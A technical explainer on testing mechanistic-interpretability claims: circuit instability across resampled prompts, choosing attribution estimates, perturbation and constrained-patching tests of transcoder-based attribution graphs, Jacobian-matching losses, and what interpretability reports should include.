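Correcting the estimates doesn't make a circuit stable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) reran circuit discovery with EAP, EAP-IG and related estimates on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 new samples from each set of prompts, paraphrased the prompts, and varied the noise they used to corrupt the inputs. They also changed settings such as whether to combine scores by the mean or the median.

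The circuits were compared using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 60 have an index of 60/140, or 0.43.

Small changes in the prompts or settings often produced very different circuits. Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on a task where GPT-2 small has to fill in a year later than the one in the prompt, and no method consistently produced similar circuits.

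They also calculated exact effects for every edge of GPT-2 small on IOI, which varied widely from prompt to prompt. Much of the instability is therefore real variation in what the model does, which no correction can remove. Gradient estimates add noise, and choosing a fixed number of edges adds more. If the 100th and 101st edges score 0.0200 and 0.0199, a tiny change in either score can change which edge is included in the circuit.

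Some of these differences may not matter, because two circuits can exclude different edges and still perform equally well. But a researcher who runs the procedure once can't tell which edges would appear again. Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the prompts and reporting how much the circuits vary.

### Choosing an estimate

Zhang and Wang recommend one second-order step for models with at least 8 billion parameters, and five steps or integrated gradients for smaller ones. The timings for Gemma-2-9B suggest using exact patches wherever possible instead, and saving approximations for cases with too many candidates:

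1. Count the exact patches first, at one forward pass per component and prompt. For the heads or whole layers of a model with up to about 10 billion parameters, there are usually few enough to run them all. This also avoids gradients for whole MLP outputs and the residual stream, where they do worst. At the speeds measured for three layers of Gemma-2-9B, patching every neuron in the model would take about 40 to 90 minutes per prompt on one GPU.
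2. If there are too many candidates and each patch is small, as with neuron outputs or dictionary features, rank them by attribution patching. Then run exact patches on the highest-ranked ones, on those with a high reliability score, and on a random sample of the rest to estimate how much the ranking missed.
3. If the patches are large and there are still too many, as with every layer's output at every token of a long prompt, use RelP for the ranking. Compare it with exact patches on a sample first, especially in a model of 7 billion parameters or more.
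4. To find a set of edges that works as a circuit, use EAP-IG or the average of the gradients on the two prompts. Repeat the search on resampled prompts, keep the edges that recur, and test the circuit as a whole.
5. For average effects over thousands of prompts, learn each component's typical error from exact patches, choosing the components to patch at random. For a few hundred prompts, spend the compute on exact patches of the largest estimates.
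6. Run the exact patch for every component that the final explanation names, whatever the size of the model.

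## Checking a traced mechanism against the original model

An exact patch shows how much a component matters, but not whether the model takes the traced steps between components. An attribution graph's edges describe the local replacement model, whose error terms force it to match the original model on one prompt. To test the steps, a researcher has to change something inside the original model and compare the effects with what the trace predicts.

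### Why an exact match proves little

The two-layer example showed that error terms correct a transcoder's value at one point but not its slope. Ameisen and colleagues compare a local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and less accurate farther away. This comparison makes the replacement model sound more accurate than it is, because a first-order Taylor approximation also has the right slope at its starting point.

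Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how ordinary training can produce a transcoder with the right values and the wrong slopes. The layer it replaces computes the absolute value of each input separately, $y_i=\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$. When Olah trained the transcoder on random inputs, it learned almost exactly these features. He then made one particular input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$, 5% of the training data, and the transcoder learned an extra feature for it:

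$$p\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

This feature handles $p$ with one active unit instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The features for the three separate inputs shifted so that they no longer responded to $p$. The transcoder had memorized an input that the layer processes like any other.

Suppose $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$. At $p$, the feature's activation is 1 and the transcoder's first three outputs are (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first input drops to 0.9, the layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

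Olah points out that matching the model layer by layer limits how far the mechanisms can diverge. A sorting program that must match another program's memory after every step has little room to use a different algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are less constrained. For example, the one trained on the XOR network skipped a step.

Testing on more inputs would help, but it can't establish that the traced mechanism uses the same method as the original model. A reader of the forum version of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* suggested testing on unfamiliar inputs, and the reply was that two programs can multiply any two numbers correctly by different methods. Changing an intermediate value is a stricter test, because programs that take different steps usually respond to the change differently.

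### The perturbation test

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model with the original as follows:

1. Run both models on the prompt and save the activations at every layer. The two sets are identical.
2. Hold the original model's attention patterns at their saved values, as in the local replacement model.
3. Make the same change in both models, at one layer and one token.
4. Let all later layers recompute. In the local replacement model, features that were inactive can now switch on.
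5. At each later layer $m$, subtract the saved activations from the new ones. This gives the original's response $\Delta_m$ and the local replacement model's response $\hat{\Delta}_m$.
6. Compare the two responses by cosine similarity and by normalized squared error.

The two measures are

$$c_m=\frac{\Delta_m\cdot\hat{\Delta}_m}{\lVert\Delta_m\rVert\,\lVert\hat{\Delta}_m\rVert},\qquad \text{NMSE}_m=\frac{\lVert\hat{\Delta}_m-\Delta_m\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta_m\rVert^2}$$

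Unlike the cosine, the squared error depends on the size of the response. If $c$ is the cosine and $r$ is the length of the replacement's response divided by the length of the original's, then $\text{NMSE}=1+r^2-2rc$. A replacement that didn't respond at all would score 1, so a value above 1 is worse than predicting no change. In the absolute-value example, the true response is (−0.1, 0, 0) and the transcoder's is (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1), which gives a cosine of 0.58 and an NMSE of 2.

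Ameisen and colleagues used three kinds of perturbation. They added a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, added a random vector, or changed a feature at an earlier layer and let its effect reach the layers under test. The replacement is most sensitive to the directions of encoder vectors, while random vectors may fall mostly in directions that are rarely active. They think changing an earlier feature produces activations closest to those the model normally produces.

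### How agreement changes with depth

One layer after the intervention, the responses had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 and an average normalized squared error of about 0.4. Across other layers and kinds of perturbation, the largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a similarity of about 0.6 to 0.8 at that distance. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalized squared error of 0.4. The averages of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore fit a response about as long as the true one and 37° away from it, but a response at the same angle and 0.6 times as long would fit equally well.

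The disagreement between the traced mechanism and the original model grows over later layers. Ameisen and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy in direction as gradual, but say the error in size can be "catastrophic". A response with a cosine of 0.8 that is three times too long has a squared error 5.2 times the squared length of the true response, so reporting only the cosine would hide most of the error.

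Researchers suspect that frozen normalization causes much of the error in the predicted size of a perturbation's effects. The original model divides the perturbed residual stream by its new length, which limits how much of a large perturbation each block receives. The local replacement model still divides by the length from before the perturbation.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the clean stream has length 1 at every layer, a perturbation of length 1 is perpendicular to it, and each of five layers adds half of the perturbation it receives. The perturbation grows to 7.6 with frozen normalization and to 3.1 with working normalization. The two final perturbations point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, but the squared error is 2.1 times the squared length of the perturbation with working normalization.

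Frozen normalization can't be the only cause, because it was frozen for all the dictionaries, yet the larger ones had worse errors in the size of the response and slightly worse errors in its direction. The larger dictionaries also reconstruct activations better, so better reconstruction did not make the response more faithful. Repeating the test with the original model's normalization also frozen would show how much of the error remains.

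Per-layer transcoders had cosines similar to those of CLTs. The per-layer transcoders' squared error was lower one layer after the intervention, but in the largest dictionaries it then grew slightly faster than the CLT's. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that errors may have fewer chances to compound along the CLT's shorter paths. Squared error depends on the size of the perturbation, so for this comparison they scaled each perturbation to change layer 6 by the same proportion.

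Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their predictions are reasonably good a few layers after a perturbation and much worse many layers after it.

### Intervening on a feature that writes to many layers

The perturbation test evaluates the local replacement model as a whole. To test one traced mechanism, a researcher changes a feature inside the original model and checks whether later features respond as the graph predicts. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) complicates this test because one feature writes to many layers.

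Subtracting the feature's decoder vector at every layer during a normal forward pass can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature at layer 1 adds 1 to the output of layer 2 and 1 to the output of layer 3. In the original model, layer 3 adds its 1 by copying what layer 2 wrote. If a researcher subtracts 1 at layer 2, layer 3 has nothing to copy, so its output also falls by 1. Subtracting another 1 at layer 3 brings the total reduction to 3, although the feature contributed only 2.

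Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and take each MLP output in that range from the clean run. To each output, they add the change in the feature's contribution, then hold the outputs at these new values. The original model computes everything after the range normally, except that its attention patterns stay frozen. In the example, the total now falls by 2.

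Holding the outputs fixed also blocks indirect effects within the range. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, suppressing a feature at layer 1 can weaken another at layer 3, but the outputs of layers 4 and 5 can't change in response. No single range captures the feature's full effect, because ending the range early omits what the feature writes to later layers, and ending it late blocks more of the model's response.

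The choice of end layer matters for the prompt that the 18-layer model completes with the acronym "DAG". The features for "Analytics" act mainly through features at layer 13 and later, which promote parts of the acronym. Suppressing the "Analytics" features should therefore have about the same effect for any range that ends before layer 13, and a smaller effect as the range extends further. Repeating the suppression with different end layers can test this prediction about where the later steps occur.

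In the case studies, Ameisen and colleagues chose the end layer at which suppressing each group of features had the largest effect on the answer's logit. This is a reasonable way to find an effect, but it makes the effect look larger than an end layer chosen in advance would.

Iterative patching recomputes the features inside the layer range, so it includes knock-on effects there. But it recomputes them with the transcoders, and errors can cascade through repeated encoding and decoding. Constrained patching is the better test of a graph because the original model computes the response after the range.

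### How well graphs predict interventions

To test whether graphs predict the effects of interventions, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how later features changed. They used constrained patching over three layers, starting at the layer where the removed feature reads the residual stream. The rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. If the data are roughly normally distributed, ranking two randomly chosen effects by their influence in the graph would give the right order about three times out of four.

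Another test measured how much removing each feature changed the next-token distribution, using KL divergence. A feature's influence over all paths predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. The longer paths therefore carry some information about a feature's actual effect on the output.

*DifFRACT* reports a similar test on the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell]. For each of 86 graphs, the experimenters removed the 30 most influential features one at a time from the original model and compared all 870 ordered pairs of those features. They used the original model because an ablation inside the local replacement model would agree with the graph by construction. The average rank correlation was 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features, and individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90.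 Attention could change in this test, so it was harder in that respect than Ameisen and colleagues' test.

DifFRACT's text graphs ranked the effects of ablations less accurately than its image graphs did, even though error terms supplied a smaller share of the input to their targets. Features supplied 84% of the input to the text targets and error terms 3.5%, compared with 46% and 30% for the image targets. Among pairs with similar predicted influence, the actual effects could differ tenfold or more.

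The sign of an effect seems easier to predict than its size. Der and colleagues compared the 40 strongest edges between layers in each of their graphs with the effects of interventions, and the signs agreed in at least 95% of cases in every graph. Correlations were weaker in longer conversations, which they attribute to accumulating higher-order effects. Weak edges may have the wrong sign more often, since a small error is enough to reverse their sign.

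When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left most of the size path intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. These results support the two separate paths, but not an exact account of how they produce the last digit.

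Birardi and Paulo extended their test of swapping state capitals to all 2,450 ordered pairs of states. Changing the labeled features produced the intended capital in 72.8% of cases. Changing random features, matched for number and distribution over layers, did so in 0.7%, and changing the most influential features, matched for total influence, did so in 4.2%. The method did less well on some other topics, such as painters' first names, where 18.9% of swaps succeeded.

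These results are good evidence that the groups represent the right concepts, especially because attention was free to change. They are weaker evidence of how strong any connection is. Birardi and Paulo amplified features 20-fold by default and searched for a better strength when that failed. They also added decoder vectors at successive layers during the forward pass, which can count an effect twice.

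### Why a graph can pass these tests and still be unreliable

A correlation of 0.72 and successful steering can occur alongside growing disagreement between the two models because these results test different things.

Steering experiments run in the original model, so errors in the local replacement model can't build up during the experiment. The graph only has to predict which features will rise or fall, and it can do this even when the local replacement model would get the size of a distant response badly wrong. A rank correlation also ignores absolute size, so it would stay at 0.72 if every predicted effect were ten times too large.

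Some of the agreement between the graph and the original model is almost automatic. Suppose a graph has the path A → B → C → output, and A contributes 2 to B's pre-activation of 3. To remove A, the experimenter subtracts the vector whose dot product with B's encoder is 2. If attention is frozen and the patching range ends at B's layer, B's pre-activation must fall to about 1, whether or not the real MLPs use A in this way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore say that direct edges are nearly guaranteed to pass this test.

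The changes in C and in the output are the real test, because the original model's own layers have to produce them. The 0.72 correlation includes pairs of features with direct edges between them, so it probably overstates how well graphs predict indirect effects. Leaving out those pairs would make the test stricter.

Most steering experiments are coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several related features together and checked only the direction of the effect. They often had to make the features' activations negative instead of setting them to zero. In the acronym example, the group of features that promotes words whose second letter is A had only a minor effect when set to −1 times its normal activation and a clear effect at −5 times. If the graph captured the whole mechanism, removing the features should have been enough. Ameisen and colleagues think their interventions capture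 only part of each mechanism.

If suppressing A doesn't change C, the traced path may be wrong, but self-repair or an activation plateau may also have hidden the effect. Varying the strength of the suppression and holding the compensating components fixed can help distinguish these explanations.

### Training for the right response

Since reconstruction loss doesn't reward the right response to a change, one remedy is to add this goal to the training loss. Olah proposes Jacobian matching, which penalizes the difference between the transcoder's slopes and the MLP's:

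$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F^2$$

The penalty uses the Frobenius norm, marked $F$, to add up the squared differences in slope. In the absolute-value example, the layer's slopes for the first three inputs form a 3×3 identity matrix, while the memorizing feature gives a matrix of all ones. The feature's reconstruction error at $p$ is zero, but its Jacobian penalty is 6, with 1 for each off-diagonal entry that should be 0.

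A layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has a Jacobian with nearly 17 million entries at every token, so computing the full penalty would be impractical. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector $v$ and compares the results. If the entries of $v$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}_v\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}v-J_{\text{TC}}v\rVert_2^2=\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F^2$$

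Each product requires only a derivative along one direction. With this term in the loss, the toy transcoder no longer memorized $p$, although the features for its three inputs remained slightly distorted.

A transcoder can correct its Jacobian with features that contribute almost nothing to its output, and an $L_1$ sparsity penalty does little to prevent this. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias is barely active, so it adds little to the penalty, but it can still have a steep slope. A tanh penalty, which is closer to counting active features, reduces the problem.

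Matching the original model's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help represent other things, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for the concept and nine small ones for the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that copied all ten singular values would reproduce the interference it was meant to remove. Nobody knows which part of the Jacobian is useful, so it is hard to decide what the transcoder should match.

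Olah calls the work very preliminary, and it tests only one artificial layer. Still, a result from a real model suggests that matching slopes is a useful goal. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied transcoder features that write to the directions Llama-3.1-8B uses for addition. Only the features that closely copy neurons, which best match the MLP's Jacobian, had strong causal effects. Removing their contributions lowered the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

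Another approach is to train replacement layers to work with the original ones, which *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* does with a "bridging loss". Without this loss, the error in the model's hidden states stayed very low, but the KL divergence rose when adapters replaced groups of layers, most of all at the end of the network. The bridging loss makes the replacement layers fit better with the rest of the model, but it doesn't directly test how they respond to a perturbation.

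For CLTs, the loss would also need to discourage skipped steps. A Jacobian-matching penalty might do this if it measured each layer's response to its own input. In the XOR network, the second layer's output has a slope of 1 with respect to the intermediate value $e$ when both XORs are true, but the CLT's slope is 0. The penalty would detect the skipped step even though the reconstruction is perfect. Whether this would work in a trained language model is an open question.

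### What to include in a report

A reader can judge a many-layer mechanism only if the report covers both the trace and the attempts to break it. It should include:

- How the researchers found the mechanism. The DifFRACT experimenters disclose that they inspected roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs before choosing their case studies. A success means less if it is the best of 150 attempts, so the report should also count the interventions that failed.
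- The type and size of the dictionary, its reconstruction error at each layer on the path, and how well the replacement model predicts when errors propagate. The share of input from error terms should appear for each important feature, as well as for the whole graph.
- The results of the perturbation test over the distance that the path covers. Agreement one layer on says little about a path of ten layers. The report should give both the cosine and the error in size, along with the kind and size of perturbation.
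- Full details of every intervention, including the features, tokens, strength and layer range, and whether attention and normalization were frozen. If the researchers tried several strengths or ranges, they should show all the results.
- Predictions about knock-on effects, made before the experiment. For the path A → B → C, the change in C matters more than the change in B. Predictions of no change are useful too. In the 18-layer model, suppressing the features for either "Michael Jordan" or "sport" greatly weakened the answer "basketball" but had less effect on the other group, which supports two parallel paths.
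- Controls that had the same chances to succeed. Random features should match the chosen ones in number and layer, and a second control should match their total influence. If the researchers searched for the best strength or range, they should do the same for the controls. When people judge the results, they shouldn't know which ones come from the intervention, a precaution the DifFRACT experimenters took in ten of their experiments.
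- A check for skipped steps, especially with a CLT. In CLT graphs of Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the top token came from features in the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs it was spread over the whole network. The forum version of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* recommends blocking what one layer passes to the next. If the behavior breaks, the later layer was using an intermediate result, and a graph without that step is wrong.
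- An account of attention if the behavior depends on where heads look. The researchers should repeat the interventions with attention free to change, or trace the patterns as Kamath and colleagues do.
- Results on other prompts. Lindsey and colleagues compare an attribution graph to an execution trace, because it can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. For the present-tense verb features in Gemma 2 2B, the experimenters wrote 20 new prompts with lists of such verbs and 20 without. The features were active where expected in 11 of the first set and in none of the second, so they are selective but don't respond to every list of verbs.
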